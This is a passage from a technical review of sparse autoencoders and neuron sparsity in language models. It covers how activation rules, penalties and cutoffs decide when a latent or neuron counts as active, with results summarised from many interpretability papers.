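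$$(m-f)^2+\lambda f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=m-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\ \text{ if } m>\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Every active latent loses $\lambda/2$. For $m=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the best value is one half, although a perfect reconstruction was possible. This is shrinkage.

JumpReLU SAEs instead use an L0 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its value. The best value is then $m$ itself if $m^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, and 0 otherwise. An L1 penalty with $\lambda=1.2$ and an L0 penalty with $\lambda=0.36$ both put the cutoff at 0.6, and they produce the ReLU and JumpReLU codes in the table, respectively.

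The researcher chooses the penalty for being active, which determines both cutoffs. Doubling the L0 penalty to 0.72 raises its cutoff to 0.85 and turns off the third latent, even though the model hasn't changed.

In a real SAE the directions overlap, so the optimiser has to find each cutoff during training. A tiny change in a cutoff usually leaves the code for a given token unchanged, so the ordinary gradient is zero. But the average loss over many tokens changes, because some scores lie close to the cutoff. *Jumping Ahead* estimates this change from the scores in a narrow window around the cutoff. The cutoff settles where dropping a latent that only just passes it would increase the reconstruction error by $\lambda$ on average.

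Shrinkage also occurs in practice. In a one-layer GELU model, ReLU SAEs produced reconstructions that were systematically too small, and the bias grew with $\lambda$, while gated SAEs showed no such bias. In the gated-encoder paper, correcting the values of a ReLU SAE while keeping its directions closed only a small part of the quality gap with gated SAEs, so the L1 penalty seems to harm the directions as well.

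Because of shrinkage, a small value in a ReLU SAE doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is only faintly present. For example, the third latent's value of 0.1 in the ReLU code comes from a score of 0.7.

### Latents that never turn on

Some latents stop activating during training and stay at zero on any text. The reconstruction doesn't depend on these dead latents, so the loss provides no gradient for updating their weights. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has been zero for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs died.

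Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues start each latent with the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, and add a second training task, in which dead latents reconstruct what the active ones missed. Only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) still uses this second task. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that dead latents in its SAEs took much longer to recover when $k$ was low, and in some of the sparsest SAEs they never fully recovered.

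A dead latent's zeros carry no information about the text, so it is worth checking that a latent activates on some text before interpreting its zeros.

### Choosing how many latents are on

The average number of non-zero latents per token is called L0. With TopK and BatchTopK, researchers set it directly. With a penalty, they have to try several values of $\lambda$ or adjust it during training. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes a controller that raises $\lambda$ when too many latents are active and lowers it when too few are. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses a similar method, but with the sum of the latent values instead of L0. Researchers still have to choose the target, and targets vary widely. For example, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained SAEs with L0 values from 50 to 820.

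Researchers have usually treated this choice as a trade-off between a simpler code and a more accurate reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that there is a correct value and that using a different one gives the latents wrong directions.

Their simplest case has two features, A and B, both of size 1. A occurs alone on 40% of tokens, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. Only one latent may be on at a time.

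| Direction of the first latent | Error when A is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly A | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A and B in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Training therefore favours the mixed direction, even if the second latent already represents B exactly. When a token has both features, the mixed latent takes the only nonzero slot, so B's own latent is exactly zero even though B is present.

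The effect also occurs with a less severe limit. In a test with five features, two of which were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. In a larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct one. Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents correct, while setting it too low affected all of them.

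The true L0 for a real language model is unknown, but the overlap between decoder directions may indicate it indirectly, because directions overlap more when many latents have absorbed parts of the same features. In the artificial data, the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes restricted to a few latents also worked best around 200. Most of the openly available SAEs tested have an L0 below 100.

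Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this measure is almost flat over a wide range in some layers, so it is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best one. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on artificial data but took a lot of tuning on real models. If L0 has to change during training, it should start too high. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 found the right features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 did not fully recover.

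A single L0 may not suit all latents either. In Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, as if that L0 were too high for some and too low for others. This favours rules such as JumpReLU that give each latent its own cutoff.

Some evidence favors lower values of $k$. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) varied $k$ from 10 to 160 and found that the share of latents with a good explanation declined as $k$ rose. Gao and colleagues found that explanations based on token patterns became worse with more active latents, while other measures improved. These findings don't necessarily contradict *Sparse but Wrong*. A low $k$ keeps mostly the strongest activations, which tend to be the easiest to explain, as they are for neurons. A latent can therefore seem easy to interpret even if its direction mixes several features. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a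 penalty to TopK and chooses the penalty strength that makes latents most monosemantic without making the reconstruction worse.

Even with the correct L0, an SAE may not recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors of 100 entries from 3,200 known features, with 20 active on average. They gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and the true L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and a fourth design did about as badly. When some features were much rarer than others, as expected in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most common features. All four still explained 71% of the variance in the vectors.

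This problem is much harder than the one in *Sparse but Wrong*, where the features were at right angles or overlapped only slightly. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its hard limit allows fewer alternative solutions. If real models store as many features per dimension as this test did, most of the rare ones may have no latent of their own, in which case no zero in the code could show that they are absent.

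### Are the zeros in the model or only in the autoencoder?

The main objection to reading these zeros as "off" is that training imposes them. A TopK SAE with $k=32$ produces 32 active latents for almost any input, even random noise. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK corresponds to a prior under which every input has the same number of active latents, and BatchTopK to one under which only the average number is fixed. The gated-encoder paper acknowledges that SAEs assume a model's computation is sparse and linear, and that conclusions drawn from them may be wrong if it isn't.

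*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that real activations are not exactly $k$-sparse in the learned directions, so some error remains whichever $k$ latents are on. A latent can also stay at zero for reasons unrelated to its feature. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a decoder direction can match a feature well while the latent almost never turns on, because TopK selects other latents instead.

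This does not prove that the boundaries are arbitrary. If features are either present or absent, the number of active latents (L0) should stay about the same when the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ changes moderately. This happened with JumpReLU on the artificial data in *Sparse but Wrong*, where L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of $\lambda$. The same test on language models would be informative. A sparse description might also be useful without matching any boundary in the model, as long as it is accurate and readable. The gated-encoder paper defends the approach on these grounds.

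Readability is weaker evidence than it seems, though. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and others had random ones. As a control, they ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent representation.

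For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations for 100 latents. It then used each explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activate the latent. In many settings, the scores for random transformers were close to those for trained ones, while the control was near chance. The gap between random and trained transformers was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could easily tell a trained one-layer model from a random one with this kind of score.

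Latents in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas those in the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract features. A random transformer still receives real text and turns different tokens into different vectors, so a latent that turns on for a single word may describe these vectors correctly. Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure may already be in the text and survive the random layers, or that the layers may add to it. In either case, a readable latent that is usually zero doesn't show that the model learned the corresponding feature.

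Korznikov and colleagues made the opposite change, keeping the trained model and randomising part of the SAE. In one version, the encoder weights stayed at their random starting values, so training could change only the cutoffs and the decoder. In another, the decoder directions were fixed. In a third, they could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

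| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits of the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which is a lot of freedom in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. Still, the results show that high scores on these measures can't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features, or that its latents are zero when those features are absent.

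Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to test the sparsity assumption. They fitted sparse codes to vectors from several small models and measured how many features each vector seemed to contain. Counting the non-zero entries overestimated the true number on artificial data, because a code often contains many tiny values. They therefore divided the sum of the values by the largest one. For example, the code (3, 0.1, 0.1) has three non-zero entries but scores 1.07 on this measure. They preferred a related measure that adds a penalty for whatever the code fails to reconstruct.

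By this second measure, the token embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and other models were much sparser than random Gaussian vectors. Every layer of four small BERT models also measured as sparse, especially the first and last. These results support the assumption, but both measures track the true number of features only up to about 20 and then level off. They would therefore be of little use for testing whether a layer has 100 or 200 active features per token, the range that matters for choosing L0.

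Gaussian vectors are also a weak baseline. The random transformers that Heap and colleagues studied would probably look sparse compared with Gaussian vectors too, because those transformers process real text. A stricter test would apply the same measures to a trained model and a randomly initialised copy on the same text.

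## When a non-zero latent should count as active

A non-zero value in a sparse autoencoder shows only that a latent passed its activation rule. With JumpReLU and a cutoff of 0.6, latents at 0.61 and 9 are both non-zero. As with neurons, we still have to decide how large a value must be before it shows that a feature is present.

### From barely on to clearly on

Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. Because character codes identify the script, the researchers could score every token automatically instead of reading a sample. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Its share is 25% among tokens where the latent is barely active and 98% among those where the latent's value is above 5.

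Arabic is about 190 times as common among tokens where the latent is weakly active as in the text as a whole, so a weak activation is evidence of Arabic. But only 25% of these tokens are Arabic, so a weak activation is not enough to conclude that a token is Arabic.

The strength of that conclusion also depends on the text. In terms of odds, a barely active value multiplies the odds of Arabic by about 256, and a value above 5 multiplies them by about 38,000. If the latent responded to Arabic and to other text in the same way everywhere, other collections would give these shares:

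| Arabic share of all tokens | Share when barely on | Share above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013% | 3% | 83% |
| 0.13% (the measured case) | 25% | 98% |
| 13% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A cutoff of 5 would be needlessly strict for a collection with a lot of Arabic news and a little too lax for one that is almost entirely source code.

One possible reason for the mixture at low values is that the automatic score is wrong about some tokens. For example, the score for a latent for DNA sequences missed strings that contained spaces or punctuation. The weak activations may also be a by-product of one particular model and autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start and found a latent in it that had a correlation of 0.91 with the first. The second latent was more specific to Arabic for activations between 0 and 1, so at least some of the first latent's weak activations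 probably have nothing to do with Arabic.

Whatever the cause, they argue that the large values are the most important to interpret correctly, for the same reason that they weight their plots by activation. They also set the latent to zero on passages from two parts of its activation range, one about twice as high as the other. In both, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens, more so in the higher part. When left active, the latent made predictions worse only for punctuation that other scripts share. This supports interpreting the latent as Arabic well below its maximum activation, but the evidence doesn't cover values barely above zero.

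This latent is specific to Arabic, but it can be zero on Arabic text, so a zero is weaker evidence than one might expect. The latent was off on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another Arabic latent was on. Arabic characters are also often split into two tokens, and the latent is usually active only on the last one.

Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because it was easy to score. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) covers a wider range of latents with an intruder test, in which a judge picks out the example that doesn't belong with the others. Random guesses are right 20% of the time. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for examples from the top tenth of a latent's activations than for those from the bottom tenth. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75% in the lower tenths. Some weak activations are therefore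 interpretable, and a single cutoff for all latents would discard them from the most interpretable latents.

### Forcing every latent to 0 or 1

If weak values are hard to interpret, one could train an autoencoder that has none, as Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They worried that autoencoders store uninterpretable information in the exact size of each value. For example, one of their ordinary latents had values in the top 70% of its range inside the documentation of Python code, but lower values in all sorts of other text.

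They changed the TopK rule slightly so that, after picking the $k$ highest scores, it sets the positive ones to 1. A jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for training, so they used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Most of their experiments used transcoders with an extra linear path from input to output, trained on SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters.

To measure interpretability, they followed Heap and colleagues in testing automated explanations, using 100 latents from each of four layers. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent based on 40 passages spread across the latent's activation range, then used it to distinguish 50 passages that activate the latent from 50 that don't. The F1 score is high only if the explanation identifies most of the activating passages and wrongly includes few of the others.

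On the test with highlighted tokens, binary latents scored at least as well as ordinary ones at every layer and every $k$. But replacing part of the model with a binary transcoder raised the model's prediction error more than using an ordinary transcoder did.

The advantage in interpretability disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent's score by how often it was active. At one layer, the most frequent binary latent was active on more than half of all tokens and had no readable meaning, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. A few such latents can make the weighted average much lower than the plain average. Suppose 99 latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one is active on 50% and scores 0.3. The plain average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.40, because that one latent accounts for more than four fifths of all activations.

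Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information in the weak values moved into the frequent latents. They suspect, but cannot prove, that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate because removing it in one place makes it appear in another.

Their own results are inconsistent on this point. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary latents scored higher even after weighting, at 0.80 versus 0.66 with highlighted tokens and 0.70 versus 0.67 on whole passages. One run is weak evidence, but it contradicts the inference.

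Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also force latents to 0 or 1, but add a penalty that depends on how often each latent is on across a batch. The penalty for a latent that is on half the time is about 50 times the penalty for one that is on for 0.1% of tokens. They report no dense latents on Llama 3.2 models. Their measure of activity may partly explain this, because it ranks latents by how unusual their values are, and a latent that is on half the time can never rank high. Still, binarising doesn't seem to make frequent latents unavoidable.

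However, in all five settings that Cho and colleagues tested, their latents had a lower average interpretability score than those of a TopK autoencoder, although in four of the five, more of their latents scored above zero. They think their method finds complex features that are hard to put into words. Another possibility is that the unreadable information has moved again, and is now spread over many rare latents instead of the few frequent ones where Quirke and colleagues saw it.

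A frequent binary latent could also be hard to interpret without being polysemantic. Suppose a model represents a quantity that can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Two binary latents of sizes 1 and 2 can reconstruct every value, but the first is on for 1 and 3 and off for 0 and 2. If the four values are equally common, this latent is on half the time, and it makes no sense on its own even though the quantity is simple. If frequent binary latents work like this, they should become interpretable when read together with the latents that accompany them.

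The uninterpretable latents do affect the model's predictions. Quirke and colleagues sorted the binary latents of one layer by interpretability, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and removed one group at a time. Removing a group had the same effect on prediction error in nearly all cases. The effect was larger only for two groups of very interpretable latents.

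A perfect score doesn't guarantee that a binary latent's zeros are reliable either. One latent for "search" and related words had perfect scores but was inactive on several instances of those words in the same passages. The test missed this because its inactive passages were random text, which rarely mentions searching.

### Latents that are on for much of the text

Ordinary autoencoders also have latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Many researchers have treated these dense latents as a fault of training, because superposition and sparse coding both assume that each feature is rare. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether they come from the training or from the model:

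1. They took an autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the directions of its dense latents.
2. They removed everything along those directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left.
3. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of latents that were not dense.

The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If the training procedure produced dense latents from any data, they should have reappeared in the new autoencoder. Training ordinary autoencoders for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

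Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that runs from −3 to 3 along one line. Together, the two can be active on almost every token. When one of them is zero, the quantity often has the sign that the other represents, as with the two halves of a neuron split by sign. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens belonged to such a pair.

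Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense latent:

| Kind | What it follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Steering the model along the latent brings up that topic |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of the next token | For some, removing the direction changes how certain the prediction is |
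| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it affects most share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | The word class predicts fairly well when the latent is on |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | A cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

Alphabet latents show why a feature can be common without being polysemantic. One latent at layer 25 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "R". The layer has 21 dense alphabet latents, which are 20% of its dense latents, so about 105 of its 16,384 latents are dense. These dense latents make up only 0.6% of the dictionary, but each is active on more than a tenth of all tokens, so on average at least ten are active per token. Setting a target for L0 therefore also determines how much of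 it these latents can take up.

This is compatible with superposition, since a model could give a few constantly needed quantities directions that hardly overlap with anything else, and store thousands of rare features in overlapping directions. It also means that a penalty on frequent activity is a poor fit for some of what a model represents, and that high frequency alone is no reason to call a latent meaningless.

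For some latents, the size of the value matters rather than whether the latent is active. Latents that track a token's position in its sentence are an example, because every token has a position. When Sun and colleagues looked for these latents, they measured how far the model's activations pointed along each latent's direction instead of using the latent's value, because they expected this measure to carry the position even below the cutoff.

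Context-binding latents are a problem for any cutoff. A pair of these latents at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along each latent and asked a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For this pair, the judge was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71% when they came from other texts. A large value may therefore have a clear meaning within one text and no fixed meaning across texts, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general property that is hard to describe.

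The six kinds cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues think some of the others may be noisy mixtures of rare features. The retraining experiment can't rule this out, because removing the directions would remove such mixtures just as it would remove true dense features.

### Silent or suppressed

A latent can be zero because the input contains nothing along its direction (the latent is silent) or because the input points away from that direction (the latent is suppressed). The score before the activation rule differs between the two cases.

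Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used this difference to find out why latents turn off when a description becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should turn on some latents for the colour and leave the shovel latents on. They recorded the active latents on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel", then added one to five adjectives. Wide enough autoencoders mostly behaved this way on artificial data with known features. In real models, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents typically turned off.

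Some of this loss may have little to do with the adjective's meaning. An extra word moves the noun one position later, which could by itself change the position latents. Bolik and colleagues also consider interference between overlapping directions, and absorption, where a latent for something specific replaces a more general one. They find that neither accounts for the whole effect.

To separate silent from suppressed latents, they looked at the scores:

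$$\text{near zero: } -\theta\le s\le\theta,\qquad \text{suppressed: } s<-\theta$$

Here $s$ is the latent's score and, for JumpReLU autoencoders, $\theta$ is the learned cutoff. In Gemma 3 270M, many of the lost latents had been active on the same word in earlier layers. Of these, about 80% had a score near zero on the noun, and few were suppressed. The latents had mostly slipped below the cutoff, so calling them "removed" would exaggerate the change.

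Other autoencoders have no learned cutoff, so Bolik and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.1. They describe it as an angular tolerance, meaning how far from a right angle a latent's direction can be and still count as unrelated to the input. Their justification starts from the number of directions that fit into $n$ dimensions if every pair is at least an angle $\phi$ apart, which is roughly

$$\exp\!\big(n\log(1/\sin\phi)\big)$$

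This number rises steeply as $\phi$ approaches zero, and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) lies beyond the steepest part. They call the choice pragmatic, and the derivation adds little justification for it. The formula concerns how close together two directions can be, which does little to establish how close to a right angle they must be to count as unrelated.

Scale is another difficulty, because a latent's score grows with the length of the model's activation vector. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.016 in size. If the activation vector has length 50 and the latent's encoder direction has length 1, an unrelated latent's score is typically about 0.8 away from zero, before any bias. A tolerance of 0.1 would then class almost half of all unrelated latents as suppressed.

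This may explain why two models didn't fit the pattern. In Mistral 7B, almost all the lost latents that had been active earlier counted as suppressed. Its autoencoder uses ReLU, so a latent that has turned off must have a score of zero or less, and only scores between −0.1 and 0 could count as near zero. In GPT-2, few of these latents fell into either class. Its autoencoder uses TopK, so many of the lost latents probably still had clearly positive scores but were outranked by other latents.

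A better tolerance would be based on the latent's own scores on unrelated text, and the latent would count as suppressed only when its score is lower than nearly all of those. Even then, a very negative score doesn't show that the model is actively suppressing something, because a latent in an opposite pair has a very negative score whenever its partner is strongly active.

### Large values that mislead

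The argument that large values matter most has an exception. Language models produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions, often the first. They help the model direct attention to those tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that massive activations distort the ranking of latents by importance.

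Delisle and Tan trained several TopK autoencoders on each of ten models, using 64 active latents and a different random start each time. They measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the model's prediction error rose. In the five most affected models, which include GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run. In GPT-2, the same was true of about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

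In the affected models, more than 90% of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction, mostly because of the massive activations. An autoencoder can rebuild this direction from many different sets of latents, and each run finds a different set. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can rebuild it when they have the same value, because their second components cancel. Setting either latent to zero leaves the other's second component uncancelled, and the model receives a large error.

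Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top latent. In the four models they tested, that removal alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The latent's apparent importance comes from how the autoencoder happened to divide up one direction, so it is poor evidence that the latent represents anything.

On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in three of the models overlapped noticeably with this one direction. Almost none were left to represent anything else about the token, so we learn almost nothing about the text by counting active latents on these tokens.

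The simplest remedy is to exclude latents that overlap with the dominant direction from the ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded those whose squared cosine with that direction was at least 0.01, less than 4% of the active dictionary. Between 77.5% and 96% of the remaining top 50 then had a match in another run. Removing the direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards had a similar effect and made the rest of the reconstruction more accurate.

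The problem was absent in the two Gemma 2 models, where the direction is less dominant, and in ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which discourages combining large values that partly cancel.

### Four ways to count

**Counting every non-zero latent as active** is right for finding out what the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction, since every non-zero latent contributes. But a non-zero value is weak evidence about what the text contains. The Arabic latent is probably more specific than most, yet 19% of the tokens on which it is active are not Arabic.

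A non-zero latent should count as active only if it exceeds a second cutoff. Researchers already use such cutoffs, sometimes without drawing attention to them. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for autoencoders, highlights only tokens where a latent exceeds 1% of its largest recorded value, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. For a latent with a maximum of 10, the cutoff is 0.1, which would keep most weak activations.

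Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, instead use a fixed cutoff, keeping a latent only where its activation exceeds 15. Raising the cutoff improved the interpretability scores but left fewer latents to interpret. The cutoff also made methods difficult to compare, because more than 3,000 latents from a TopK autoencoder passed it but only about 200 from a crosscoder, a related method that combines several layers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a lower cutoff would probably suit the crosscoder better.

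Fixed and relative cutoffs can disagree completely about the same token, as four invented latents show:

| Value on this token | Largest recorded value | Above 1? | Above 10% of its maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 80 | yes | no |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| 0.2 | 50 | no | no |

A cutoff set relative to a latent's maximum activation handles differences in scale, but a single extreme token can raise that maximum so much that the latent counts as inactive on every other token. The most defensible way to choose a cutoff is to use labelled text, as with the Arabic latent, but this takes work for each latent. Any second cutoff also sets more true cases to zero.

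Binarising latents gives each one a yes-or-no value, which makes sets of active latents easy to compare. Training with binary latents also removes weak values altogether, but it can raise the model's prediction error and produce latents that activate often and can't be interpreted. Converting ordinary latents afterwards avoids retraining, but it treats a barely active Arabic latent the same as one with an activation of 8.

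Cho and colleagues tested a compromise that combines several binary units into one value with a few possible levels. With four units per value, the reconstruction error at one layer fell by 40%, but the number of latents that were active often enough to study fell from 5,464 to 2,841.

**Weighting by size** counts every value in proportion to its magnitude, so a value of 8 counts 16 times as much as 0.5. This needs no cutoff, and weak activations have little influence unless there are very many. If the latents' output directions differ in length, weights used across latents should include that length. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that sampling latents uniformly can underrepresent those that contribute most to the model's behaviour, and weighting corrects for this.

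The weighted total measures how much a latent contributes, so deciding whether a single token is Arabic still requires a cutoff. Massive activations can also dominate the total, so before weighting, one should leave out the tokens where they occur or at least report those tokens separately.

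## Training models whose own neurons are often zero

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, and the researchers who train it choose the rule that produces its zeros. If a model's own neurons output exact zeros, researchers can see which neurons are inactive without relying on a second network. But the neurons with nonzero outputs may be no easier to understand, and models with exact zeros have often been worse at predicting text.

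### Zeros in ReLU transformers

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) counted zeros in T5, a family of Google text models from 2019, and in ViT, an image model in which they replaced GELU with ReLU. Before training, about half of the activations in T5-Base were non-zero, as expected from random weights. After training, which included no penalty to encourage zeros, an average of 2.7% were non-zero across layers, with a range of 1.1% to 12.0%. A block of T5-Base has 3,072 neurons, so about 83 are on for a typical token.

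A low share of active neurons is not evidence that those neurons respond to anything meaningful. When Li and colleagues trained ViT on images with random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were still on. Images made of random pixels also led to sparse activations. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity, because in a simplified model the first training steps push activations down.

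Wider T5 models had a lower percentage of active neurons but more of them in total, much like the Gemma 3 models under a cutoff.

The zeros can also be distributed in very different ways. Li and colleagues found no neuron in the first layer of T5-Base that stayed at zero on all of about 410,000 tokens. Wild and Anderson found many such neurons in a six-layer model they trained with 32,768 neurons per block (*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, 2024). They separately counted the neurons that were on for a single token, for at least one token in a passage of 512, and for at least one token in a batch of 8,192.

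| Layer | On per token | On somewhere in a passage | On somewhere in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Second | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| Sixth | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers look similar on a single token but differ across the batch. Nearly 87% of the first layer's neurons are zero on every token in the batch, so their zeros carry no information about any particular token. In the last layer, almost every neuron is on for at least one token. Among neurons that are on at least once in a passage, the median neuron is on for 0.6% of the tokens in the last layer, or about three of 512, and 13.5% in the first. Wild and Anderson suggest that the last layers are closer to a code of yes-or-no features, while in the first layer more of the information is in the size of the values. If so, reducing activations to on and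 off loses more information in the first layer.

A neuron that responds only to something rare could look dead in a batch of 8,192 tokens. To check for this, Wild and Anderson identified the neurons that were off throughout one batch after 50,000 of their million training steps, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy didn't change, whereas performance collapsed when they did the same with randomly chosen neurons. The label "dead" is less reliable very early in training, since 12% of the last layer's neurons were off in the first batch and came on later.

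A second model, trained with only as many neurons in each layer as the first had used, performed worse but still left a similar share of its neurons unused. The number of neurons that are ever on is therefore a poor estimate of how many a model needs.

### Reading OPT with only on and off

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) tested how much they could learn from recording only whether each neuron's activation was zero. They studied OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022. T5 and OPT are old models, and the figures for them don't carry over to current models with SwiGLU.

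In some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active in over 20 million tokens. These neurons were in the first half of the network, and every neuron in the second half was active at least once. Some of the inactive neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in that sample.

Many of the other neurons in the first half detect particular tokens. Voita and colleagues found them as follows:

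1. Pick the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones on which the neuron is on at least 95% of the time.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

This procedure tests both specificity and sensitivity, so both zero and non-zero values are informative. If a "weather" detector is on, the token is almost certainly a form of "weather", and if the detector is off, it almost certainly isn't. One exception is the start-of-text marker, which Voita and colleagues left out because it causes most of the activations of many neurons.

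The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers don't. The output vectors of over 80% of the detectors point away from the tokens that trigger them. For example, the "weather" detector promotes "patterns" and "conditions" as next tokens and suppresses "weather". A neuron that is active for a word can therefore be removing that word from the representation.

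Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text. In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in the second layer are on for different ranges of positions and together cover every position. A researcher who compared only the texts that activate such a neuron would find no pattern. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if the mutual information between its on-off state and the position exceeded 0.05. A neuron would pass this fairly low threshold by being on for 34% of tokens in the first half of a text and 66% in the second. Some positional neurons follow position almost perfectly, but others may also respond to content.

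The binary reading gave its clearest results for single tokens and positions. Voita and colleagues suggest that later layers have to represent too many fine-grained concepts to give each its own neurons. It is harder to tell what a non-zero value in those layers means about the text.

### What exact zeros cost

Zhang and colleagues trained four 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same data, changing only the activation function. The first used plain ReLU and the second used SwiGLU. The third used ReGLU, which replaces the SiLU in SwiGLU with ReLU, so its activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)\,q$ is exactly zero whenever the gate pre-activation $p$ is negative. The fourth used squared ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2$, without a gate.

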